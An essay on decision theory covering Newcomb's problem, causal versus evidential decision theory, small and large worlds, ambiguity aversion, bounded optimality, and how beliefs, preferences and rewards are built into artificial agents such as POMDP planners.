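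| | Passes either way (0.3) | Passes only if he studies (0.5) | Fails either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utilities are again 6 and 3, and because studying is much better in the middle column, neither action dominates the other. Savage used this method for the rotten egg, and it keeps actions and states independent. Jeffrey's formula doesn't require such care in choosing the states, but the two methods disagree when an action is evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about.

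### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example of this in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The agent knows that the transparent box contains $1,000 and that the opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent also knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

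| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal money. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

and taking two is worth

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

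The agent should therefore take one box. But taking both gives the agent 1,000 dollars more in each column, and nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the opaque box. So the agent should take both.

Jeffrey's formula favours taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability $t$, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000t$ and two are worth $1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000t$, so the first value is higher whenever $t$ is above 0.5005.

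Some more realistic cases have the same structure. Suppose a gene causes both migraines and a taste for chocolate, and chocolate itself is harmless. Eating chocolate is then evidence that a migraine is coming, so Jeffrey's formula can rank avoiding chocolate above eating it, even for someone who loves it, though avoiding it would not prevent the migraine. Defenders of the formula often reply that a person who notices the craving already has this evidence and learns nothing more by eating. That is a good answer for chocolate but does not help with the boxes, where the choice itself is, by stipulation, evidence about the prediction, whatever the agent has noticed about its own inclinations.

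The prisoner's dilemma can be another such case, if each player knows that the other thinks in the same way. In one version, attacking a peaceful opponent has a utility of 10, mutual peace 8, mutual attack 6 and being attacked while peaceful 0. If each player thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other will make the same choice as they do, staying peaceful is worth 7.2 by Jeffrey's formula and attacking 6.4, even though attacking is better whatever the other player does.

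### Causal decision theory

In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed a way to make expected utility agree with dominance. He asked how likely it is that the million would be there if the agent were to take one box, rather than how likely it is given that the agent takes one box. The choice doesn't affect the earlier prediction, so the million would be there, or not, whichever choice the agent made. If $q$ is the agent's credence that the million is there, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two are worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so the agent should take both whatever $q$ is.

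Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. They called it causal decision theory and called Jeffrey's approach evidential decision theory. They said Jeffrey's formula measures how welcome the news of an action would be, while theirs measures how well the action serves the agent's goals. News that the agent had taken one box would be very welcome, since it would mean that the agent was probably rich, but taking one box would do nothing to make the agent rich.

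Stalnaker's conditionals cause trouble when chance is involved. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. In 1981 Lewis avoided this by building causation into the states. He defined a dependency hypothesis as a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its present actions. If $K_i$ are these hypotheses, the agent should maximise

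$$EU(a) = \sum_i p(K_i)\, u(K_i \,\&\, a).$$

The columns in the student's second table, such as "passes only if he studies", are simple dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that, whatever the agent does, the million is there, or that it is missing. Causal decision theory can therefore be seen as Savage's theory with a rule for choosing states. It keeps the separation between actions and states that Jeffrey gave up.

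The usual objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one get richer. With a 99% accurate predictor, they average 990,000 dollars, while people who take both average 11,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. A person who takes both boxes and finds 1,000 dollars would have got nothing by taking one. Howard Sobel argued that even being certain of getting a million dollars would not justify taking one box, because the agent would still have done better to take both.

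Causal theorists can accept that an agent with advance warning should try to become the sort of person who takes one box, since this would affect the prediction. They say it is rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it once the predictor has filled the box. This position is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that a person who prepared sensibly and left with a million dollars chose irrationally.

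Intuitions about ordinary decisions don't seem to settle the matter, as Paul Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*. In most of life, as with the student, an action is evidence of a good result because it causes that result, so the theories lead to the same choice.

Causal decision theory doesn't entirely separate beliefs from choices either. Gibbard and Harper describe a man who learns that Death, an excellent predictor, has arranged to meet him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. If he is inclined to stay in Damascus, he becomes almost sure that Death will be there, so he should go to Aleppo. But once he is inclined to go to Aleppo, he should stay in Damascus, because his credence about where Death will be changes with his inclination.

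### Binmore's two games

Binmore thinks Nozick's problem rests on a contradiction. In his version, the first box contains two dollars or nothing, and the second contains one dollar. Alice chooses between them, and Bob predicts her choice perfectly. The story assumes that Alice moves after Bob, that Bob knows what she will choose, and that she has more than one choice. Binmore says no game can satisfy all three assumptions, so it isn't surprising that people can derive conflicting advice.

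He constructs two games, each of which drops an assumption. In one, Alice chooses first and Bob sees her choice before he fills the box. If he puts in two dollars when she takes one box and nothing when she takes both, she gets two dollars for taking one box and one dollar for taking both. Taking one box is then better, and it is not a dominated choice, because Bob's choice depends on hers. In the other game, Bob fills the box first without knowing what Alice will choose, so she gets a dollar more by taking both, whatever he has done. The arguments for taking one box and for taking both therefore apply to different games.

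Wolpert and Benford (2010) reach a similar conclusion in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* using Bayes nets, diagrams that show which variables depend on which. They find that the arguments for taking one box and for taking two assume different, incompatible nets, and that specifying the net removes the conflict. In their analysis, the predictor's accuracy, the focus of much earlier work, is irrelevant.

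Binmore admits that the contradiction goes away if Bob is sometimes wrong. All three assumptions can then hold in a game where chance sometimes takes away Alice's opportunity to choose differently from Bob's prediction. Suppose she lacks this opportunity 98% of the time, and matches his prediction half the time when she is free to choose. Bob is then right 99% of the time. But whenever Alice is free to choose, she gets a dollar more by taking both boxes. Binmore concludes that changing the numbers can't make a dominated strategy the best choice, so he and the causal theorists agree about what to do.

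He treats the prisoner's dilemma between two similar thinkers in the same way. He says that if the players' choices are correlated at all, they are not choosing independently and so are not playing the prisoner's dilemma.

This explains well why the argument about a perfect predictor makes no progress, but it is less convincing for an imperfect one. A friend who knows someone's habits may predict with 99% accuracy whether that person will take an umbrella, and nobody would say that the person has a choice on only a few mornings. The friend only needs to know the preferences and beliefs that will produce the choice, not to see the choice or prevent a different one. If Bob predicts Alice's choice this way, he can move first and be very reliable while she still has both options.

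Supporters of logical decision theory, a more recent proposal, start from this kind of prediction. *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives their rule as deciding "as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm". If the predictor works out what Alice's decision procedure will produce, and she then follows that procedure, its output determines both the prediction and her choice. On this view, she should choose as if she were settling both, and take one box. A causal theorist will reply that the prediction was made before she reached the boxes, so nothing she works out now can put a million dollars in an empty box.

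## Does the model hold when the agent cannot foresee everything?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows what each box could contain and how much each choice would pay in each case. In real decisions, agents seldom know all the possibilities and their outcomes. Savage distinguished small worlds, in which the agent can examine every contingency beforehand, from large ones, in which it can't.

### Looking before leaping

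Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent that took the first to its extreme would choose one plan for the rest of its life, covering every state of the world that might matter. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could come close to doing it. Even a picnic or a game of chess, he thought, was too much to plan this way. He believed people cope by confining their attention to a part of the problem small enough to think through. He could not say how to choose that part, and considered the choice a matter of judgement and experience.

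A small world can mislead the agent through what it leaves out. Suppose Jones has a credence of 1/3 that he will move somewhere sunny, and any car he might win would be worth twice as much to him there. If he considers only bets with cars as prizes, he will bet on the move as if his credence were

$$\frac{1/3 \times 2}{1/3 \times 2 + 2/3 \times 1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

These bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and Savage recognized that the credences that fit a small world may differ from those the agent would have in a fuller one.

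Binmore treats the restriction to small worlds as central to the theory. The axioms require consistency, but he sees no particular virtue in consistency unless the agent has worked to achieve it. The agent begins with snap judgements. It should then ask what it would believe after each possible course of events, and revise its answers until they are consistent with one another.

Suppose the agent at the door has a credence of 0.3 in rain, and thinks a grey sky and a clear one equally likely. Its credence in rain is 0.8 when it imagines a grey sky and 0.1 when it imagines a clear one. These judgements conflict, because the last two imply an overall credence of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. The agent could decide that 0.8 was too hasty and lower it to 0.5, which brings the overall figure back to 0.3, or it could keep 0.8 and raise the overall figure to 0.45. Either revision satisfies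 the axioms. Binmore thinks the agent should consider how confident it is in each judgement.

An agent with one yes-or-no fact to learn has two cases to imagine. Twenty such facts produce more than a million cases, and forty produce more than a trillion. In a large world, the agent can't even list the facts.

### Bayes' rule and surprises

An agent that learns $F$ should, by Bayes' rule, change its credence in $E$ to

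$$p(E \mid F) = \frac{p(E \text{ and } F)}{p(F)}.$$

Many economists think rational learning means starting with a set of credences, called a prior, and updating it by Bayes' rule. Binmore thinks Savage's agent works in the opposite direction. It first decides what it would believe in every contingency, and once these beliefs are consistent with one another, a single prior will generate them all. Bayes' rule then only saves the agent from having to remember each belief separately.

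Now suppose the agent has only considered rain and dry weather, and hears a warning of hailstones big enough to injure people. Hail is not in $B$, so the agent has no credence in it. If we add it with a credence of zero, the formula requires dividing by zero. If we give it a positive credence, we must get that number from something other than Bayes' rule.

Binmore argues that a surprise can also justify revising old comparisons of likelihood. An agent with limited time will think hard about likely events and only briefly about unlikely ones. When an unlikely event happens, the agent should think again, and may reasonably reverse its opinion about which of two other events is more likely. In a small world this would be a mistake, because the agent has already considered everything it might learn. But Binmore says nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that velocities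 near the speed of light don't combine by simple addition.

John Kay and Mervyn King, in *Radical Uncertainty*, blame the failures of macroeconomic models on wars, inventions and other events that the models could not anticipate. Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, replies that his father's theory is still useful. He argues that someone who wants to build an airliner will learn more from a paper aeroplane than from a realistic model made of plastic blocks, because only the paper one flies. This is a good reason to study small worlds first, but it doesn't show which of their lessons will hold in a large one.

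### The Ellsberg urn

Even an agent that can list every state may be unable to settle on a credence. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays the same prize if it wins:

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win | lose | lose |
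| Bet 2 | lose | win | lose |
| Bet 3 | win | lose | win |
| Bet 4 | lose | win | win |

People usually prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. They know that bet 1 wins with probability 1/3 and bet 4 with probability 2/3, but they don't know the chances for the other two. If they maximise expected utility, preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means that

$$p(\text{red}) > p(\text{black}),$$

and preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means that

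$$p(\text{black}) + p(\text{yellow}) > p(\text{red}) + p(\text{yellow}).$$

Subtracting $p(\text{yellow})$ from both sides of the second line gives $p(\text{black}) > p(\text{red})$, which contradicts the first, so no credences fit both choices, whatever the prize is worth. As in the Allais paradox, the choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair have the same result if the ball is yellow.

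Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, and many experiments have reproduced it. Binmore points to several that found little of it, including one he published with two colleagues in 2012. He thinks the crucial difference is whether subjects can suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. In a 2009 experiment by Briony Pulford, asking subjects whether they trusted the experimenter increased ambiguity aversion.

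Suspicion could make the usual choices consistent with expected utility. Suppose a subject thinks the experimenter will fill the urn to make her more likely to lose whichever bet she chooses, leaving a 0.2 chance of black if she chooses bet 2 and a 0.2 chance of yellow if she chooses bet 3. Her chance of winning is then 0.33 with bet 1 and 0.2 with bet 2, and 0.67 with bet 4 and 0.53 with bet 3. The state depends on her action, as it does for the student who might not study. But suspicion can't explain the choices of someone who trusts the experimenter completely and still prefers known chances.

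### Replacements for a single credence

Savage attempted a theory for large worlds in the second half of his book, but *Making decisions in large worlds* reports that those who know about it usually call it a failure. He proposed minimax regret, which Binmore rejects because adding an option can reverse the choice between two others, as the linen suit did.

A popular alternative gives the agent a set of credence functions instead of one. The agent judges each bet by its lowest expected utility under any function in the set. If the urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60, bets 1 to 4 score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which matches the usual choices.

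The drawback is that the agent may pay to reverse its own decisions. Suppose it holds bet 3 and pays 0.1 to exchange it for bet 4. The trader then announces whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and the agent has wasted 0.1. If it isn't, and the agent updates every probability function by Bayes' rule, the lowest probability of red is 1/3 and the lowest probability of black is 0, so the agent pays another 0.1 to get bet 3 back. Either way, it would have done better to keep bet 3. An agent that foresees the second exchange can avoid the loss by refusing the first, but then it has to keep bet 3 even though it prefers bet 4.

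Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, proposes a theory for an agent that a surprise has just forced to expand its list of states. Such an agent has credences in some events, which Binmore calls measured, but not yet in others. The lower probability $p_*(E)$ of an event is the probability of the largest measured event contained in it, and the upper probability $p^*(E)$ is the probability of the smallest measured event that contains it. The agent values a bet on $E$ at a weighted average of the two:

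$$\pi(E) = (1-\alpha)\,p_*(E) + \alpha\,p^*(E).$$

In Ellsberg's urn, the agent has a credence of 1/3 in red and 2/3 in "not red", but none in black. Among the events to which the agent assigns a credence, the largest one contained in black is the impossible event, and the smallest one containing black is "not red". The probability of black is therefore between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet | Lower | Upper | Average, $\alpha = 1/2$ | Geometric mean |
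|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2: black | 0 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3: red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 4: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If $\alpha$ is less than 1/2, the agent makes the usual choices. But Binmore argues that only $\alpha = 1/2$ is rational, which makes the agent indifferent within each pair. A bet illustrates his reasoning. It wins if the ball is black and a fair coin lands heads, or if the ball is not black and the coin lands tails. Whatever the colour, the chance of winning is 1/2. Yet the lower probability is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1/3 = 1/6$ and the upper is $0.5 \times 2/3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5/6$, so the agent values the bet at 1/2 only if it gives the two equal weight.

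Two years later Binmore found the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two probabilities, more attractive. It produces ambiguity aversion without further assumptions, and Bayes' rule can still be used to update upper and lower probabilities. However, it gives the coin bet a value of only 0.37. An agent that makes the usual choices under either formula therefore undervalues a bet that has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

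Binmore's theory also drops the assumption that the values of separate events add up. He imagines a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table who has learned only that low and high numbers are equally likely. For her, each of the 36 numbers would have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1/2. If she weighted the two equally, she would value a bet on any one number at 1/4 of the prize. If she bought all 36 bets separately at those prices, she would pay nine times the most she could win. Binmore calls his rule "expectant utility" because he intends it as a stopgap until the agent has learned enough to form credences again.

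### Growing awareness

The hail warning left open how to add a state to $B$. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, answer by building states out of actions and consequences. A state in their theory specifies which consequence each action would have. If the actions are taking and leaving the umbrella, and the consequences are staying dry and getting soaked, there are $2^2 = 4$ states:

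| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | dry | dry | soaked | soaked |
| Leave | dry | soaked | soaked | dry |

State 1 is a dry day and state 2 is ordinary rain. State 3 is rain that the umbrella can't keep out, and state 4 is hard to imagine. Suppose the agent assigns these states credences of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0.

The agent can make three kinds of discovery. If it learns of a new consequence, such as injury from hail, the number of states rises to $3^2 = 9$. If it learns of a new action, such as calling a taxi, the number rises to $2^3 = 8$, because each old state splits in two depending on whether the taxi would keep the agent dry. It may also learn that a state it had ruled out is possible, for example because its umbrella leaks. Karni and Vierø give the historical example of a hospital in Panama where French doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls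 of water to keep ants away. The doctors did not suspect that mosquitoes breeding in the water could spread yellow fever.

In all three cases, Karni and Vierø's axioms require the agent to keep the ratios between its old credences. If the agent gives the new hail states a total credence of 0.1, its credence in a dry day falls from 0.7 to 0.63 and its credence in ordinary rain from 0.3 to 0.27, so the ratio stays at 7 to 3. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because the agent scales its old credences down to make room for new states, whereas Bayes' rule, when it eliminates states, scales up the credences of those that remain by the same factor.

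The theory does not determine how much credence the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine the agent's prior either. A more serious doubt is whether the ratios should stay fixed, since a hail warning suggests unsettled weather and so should make rain more likely compared with a dry day. One reply is that the agent first adds hail to the states it considers and then updates on the warning as evidence. This works if someone merely mentions that hail exists, but it is harder to apply when the agent learns about a possibility by seeing it happen. It also doesn't answer Binmore's point that a surprise may lead the agent to rethink its old judgements.

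*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) allows an agent's awareness to be limited in two ways. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island may not consider a tsunami at all, or may consider one without distinguishing the directions it could come from. The planner's list of outcomes can be limited in the same ways. When awareness changes, the planner's credences in the events that remain keep the same ratios to one another, as in Karni and Vierø's theory. The utilities of the remaining outcomes may change, but the relative sizes of the differences between them stay the same. If awareness never changes, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's.

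These agents respond to discoveries but do not expect any. A traveller, by contrast, may carry spare cash to prepare for events she has not imagined. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) model an agent that assigns a credence to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence, whatever it turns out to be.

### Limited computation

An agent may know every state and still lack the time to find the best action. A chess player sees every piece and knows the rules, but can't work through every possible game. The economist Herbert Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns what an agent chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how it chooses. His best-known procedure is satisficing, in which the agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset standard, called its aspiration level.

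Suppose someone is shopping for an umbrella. Each shop sells one, with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and visiting a shop costs 0.45. A shopper with an aspiration level of 7 buys the first umbrella worth at least 7. This happens to be the best level. If the shopper has found an umbrella worth exactly 7, the next shop has a 0.3 chance of offering a better one, which would be better by 1.5 on average, so the expected gain from another visit is $0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.45$, which equals the cost.

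In this example, satisficing is just a way of maximising expected utility with search costs included. But to calculate the level of 7, the shopper needed to know the range of umbrellas, and the calculation also takes time. If we count that time too, the shopper needs a further calculation to decide whether the first is worth doing, and so on. Simon's shopper avoids the regress by starting with a standard that seems reasonable, but nothing guarantees that the standard is a good one.

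The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by evaluating programs instead of individual decisions. They note that a chess program could be designed to find the right move and still take $10^{50}$ times too long. For a machine $M$, let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs it can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ in a range of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal agent runs

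$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

the program with the highest expected utility. The feasible set now contains programs rather than actions, and the time each program takes counts against it. The program itself need not contain a utility function or calculate an expected utility.

One of their examples is a machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three methods:

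| Method | Time needed | Quality of result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the machine knows that it has six seconds, it should use the medium method. But suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. The slow method finishes in time with probability 0.3, so using it alone is worth $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Russell and Subramanian calculate that running all three in order, from fast to slow, is worth 0.25. With probability 0.5 the letter arrives when only the fast method has finished, and with probability 0.3 it arrives after the medium method has finished too, which gives $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Using the medium method alone is also worth 0.25, so both programs do better than the slow method alone, even though the slow method gives the best results when it finishes.

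Limits on computation can change which strategies are stable. If two players with unlimited reasoning know how many times they will play the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with sufficiently limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

Bounded optimality is always possible, because some program is always the best that a given machine can run. But that program can be hard to find. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which is best at chess. Their definition also assumes that the designer can list the environments the agent might face and say how probable each is, which moves the problem of foresight from the agent to the designer. *Are rational actor models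 rational outside small worlds* contrasts a tin-can manufacturer, who can use geometry to show that no other design would use less tin, with an aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system. The aircraft will meet conditions that are too complex and uncertain for the manufacturer to make a similar claim.

### Adapting instead of calculating

Binmore defends the model as a description of behaviour without assuming that agents calculate anything. He thinks evolution and learning can lead them to behave as if they were optimising, provided they have had time to adapt.

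An agent that knows nothing about probability could remember how well its mornings went with and without the umbrella, and come to favour whichever option has the higher average. If it rains on 30% of mornings, the averages will approach 7.4 with the umbrella and 7.0 without it, so the agent will end up taking the umbrella, as an expected-utility maximiser would. An observer could attribute to it a credence of 0.3 in rain, although it has never considered how likely rain is.

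This takes a long time because a morning without the umbrella is worth either 0 or 10, so chance has a large effect on the averages. The agent would need about 550 mornings of each kind before the expected gap of 0.4 was twice as large as the typical error due to chance. If the climate then changed so that it rained on only 20% of mornings, leaving the umbrella would be worth 8.0 on average and taking it 7.6, but the agent would keep taking it until it had enough new experience.

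The defence therefore applies best to choices that people make often, under stable conditions and with clear results. Binmore says economists generally agree that people in markets frequently behave as rational theories predict. He accepts that laboratory experiments have been much less favourable, particularly to expected utility. This is roughly what we would expect if good choices depend on practice, since few people have had much practice with bets like those on Ellsberg's urn. But the defence could become untestable if economists blamed every failed prediction on a lack of time to adapt. To avoid this, they need to say in advance how much experience is enough, and check whether behaviour moves towards the prediction as people gain it.

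Adaptation can work in some worlds too large to think through. A taxi driver could never list everything that might happen in a city's traffic, but may still learn to choose good routes after years of driving. Experience can't prepare the driver for an event unlike any before it, so the defence gives no reason to expect a good choice there.

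## How are the four elements built into artificial agents?

An engineer who builds an agent has to build in the beliefs and preferences that an economist would infer from its choices. One standard design is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adopted from operations research. The paper's opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner and still not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

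### The parts of the design

A POMDP has a set of actions and a set of states, as the umbrella problem did. It replaces the function $D$ with transition probabilities, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the immediate payoff of each action in each state. An observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$.

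| Element | Part of the design |
|---|---|
| Feasible set | the action set |
| Preferences | the reward function |
| Beliefs | the belief state, a credence for every state |
| Choice principle | the policy, calculated to maximise expected total reward |

The umbrella agent chooses once, but this agent keeps choosing, so its reward is a sum over time. It maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

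where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The same formula fits an agent that doesn't discount the future but faces a 10% chance at each step that the run will end.

The agent never sees the state directly. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it replaces its old belief state $b$ with

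$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The agent updates its belief state by Bayes' rule, adjusted because its action may have changed the state. Suppose a robot is in a row of four squares, where the third is its goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way, and a wall at each end stops it. At first the robot gives squares 1, 2 and 4 a credence of 1/3 each. After it moves east and doesn't see the goal, these credences become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. If the model is correct, the belief state contains everything in the robot's past that bears on where it is now, so the robot can forget the rest.

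To score an action, the agent averages the reward over its belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this may seem strange, since the agent appears to earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state. But a robot can't convince itself that it has arrived in order to earn more reward, because the component that updates its beliefs uses only the old belief state, the last action and the latest observation, and not the reward function. The design therefore rules out the fox's wishful thinking, as long as the agent cannot tamper with its own parts.

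The policy is an imperfect match for reason because it assigns an action to each belief state, which makes it more like a list of answers than a rule for finding them. The designer, or a planning program, produces the list in advance by applying the choice principle. If the designer then changes the rewards, the agent will keep acting on the old ones until someone recalculates the policy.

### The tiger problem

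Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the doors at random and the problem starts again.

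If $b$ is the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$. Two sounds from the left raise the credence to $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, or about 0.97.

| What the agent has heard | Credence that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −45 |
| One sound from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
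| Two sounds from the left | 0.97 | 6.7 |

An agent that acted only on the most probable state would open a door after one sound and lose 6.5 on average. To choose well, an agent has to keep track of how sure it is. Listening is an ordinary action that the agent compares with the others, so the design needs no special rule for gathering information.

The right choice also depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Otherwise it should listen, because listening has the smallest expected loss. With two steps left, it should listen first, however sure it is. If it opened a door, the tiger would move, and the agent would reach its last step with no information about where the tiger is.

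When there is no fixed end, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent then listens about 2.7 times per door and gains about 4.0 after subtracting the penalty for listening. If it waited for a lead of three, it would listen about 4.2 times and gain about 5.2. The shorter wait is better here because a new prize follows each door, and it earns more per step, about 1.08 against 0.98 if we ignore discounting. The longer wait would be better if the agent could open only one door and had unlimited time. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five.

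The designer used beliefs to work out this policy, but an agent that follows it doesn't have to store any probabilities. It can just keep count of the lead and open a door when the lead reaches two. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a controller a plan graph.

### Which preferences can a reward express?

The tiger agent's preferences consist entirely of the rewards 10, −100 and −1. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can express any goal this way, as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences it holds for in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

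One approach starts from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then give the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in its history's utility. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent may not remember it all. The usual designs need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

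Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, about how an earlier event affects preferences between later ones. They prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if some utility $u$, reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ represent them and satisfy

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with event $t$ and continues with $h$, and $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. So putting the same event in front of two histories may shrink the difference between their utilities but cannot reverse their order.

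Suppose we want a robot to water a plant once, on either Monday or Tuesday. Whether it should water on Tuesday depends on whether it watered on Monday, so no Markov reward for watering and resting can express this goal. We can fix this by letting the robot observe the soil, then rewarding it for watering dry soil and penalising it for watering wet soil. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no Markov reward, and it provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

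Other goals conflict with the original four axioms, and a better view of the soil would not help. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Imagine a taxi that should earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one near miss per hundred trips:

| Plan | Earnings per trip | Near misses per hundred trips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 4 | 1 |
| Fast route | 8 | 2 |
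| Coin toss between the slow route and staying parked | 2 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between the fast route and staying parked | 4 | 1 |

The taxi should prefer the slow route to the fast one, because the fast one breaks the limit. But it should prefer the coin toss with the fast route to the coin toss with the slow route, so mixing each route with the same alternative reverses their order. An engineer could instead give the taxi a fixed penalty for each near miss, but that would change its preferences, because it would then accept more near misses if fares rose enough.

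*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis also excludes goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. The agent with no preference between the Fabergé egg and its wedding album could not have a reward function. A designer might want an agent to pursue both justice and mercy without ranking every combination of the two.

The ranking can belong to the agent's designer rather than to the agent. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who has preferences over their own observations and sends the agent a number, the reward, at each step. If the designer's preferences obey the axioms, some stream of rewards fits them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer will find it.

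### Is intention a fifth element?

Even with a good reward function, planning takes a lot of computation. A plan for the tiger problem must specify an action after each possible series of sounds. With four steps left, a plan covers 15 situations with three possible actions in each, which gives $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, possible plans. With five steps left, there are about 600 trillion. Planning programs can skip most of these, but a robot in a busy building still can't recompute its best plan at every corner.

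In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people face the same difficulty and cope with it by forming intentions. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has stopped weighing whether to travel and thinks only about how to get to the station. An intention in this sense is a commitment that limits how often the person reconsiders. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff helped turn this idea into a software design, the belief-desire-intention system, which stores the agent's current commitments alongside its beliefs and desires.

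Suppose a delivery robot has decided to take the lift. Stopping at the next corner to plan again would lower its utility by 0.5. If there is a 5% chance that something has changed and another route is now better by 6, planning again gains 0.3 on average, which is less than 0.5, so the robot should carry on. If the chance is 10%, the average gain is 0.6 and the robot should plan again. A designer who knows how often the building changes can use that rate to set how strongly the robot commits to its plans. Choosing that strength is a question of which program works best on a limited machine, as in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

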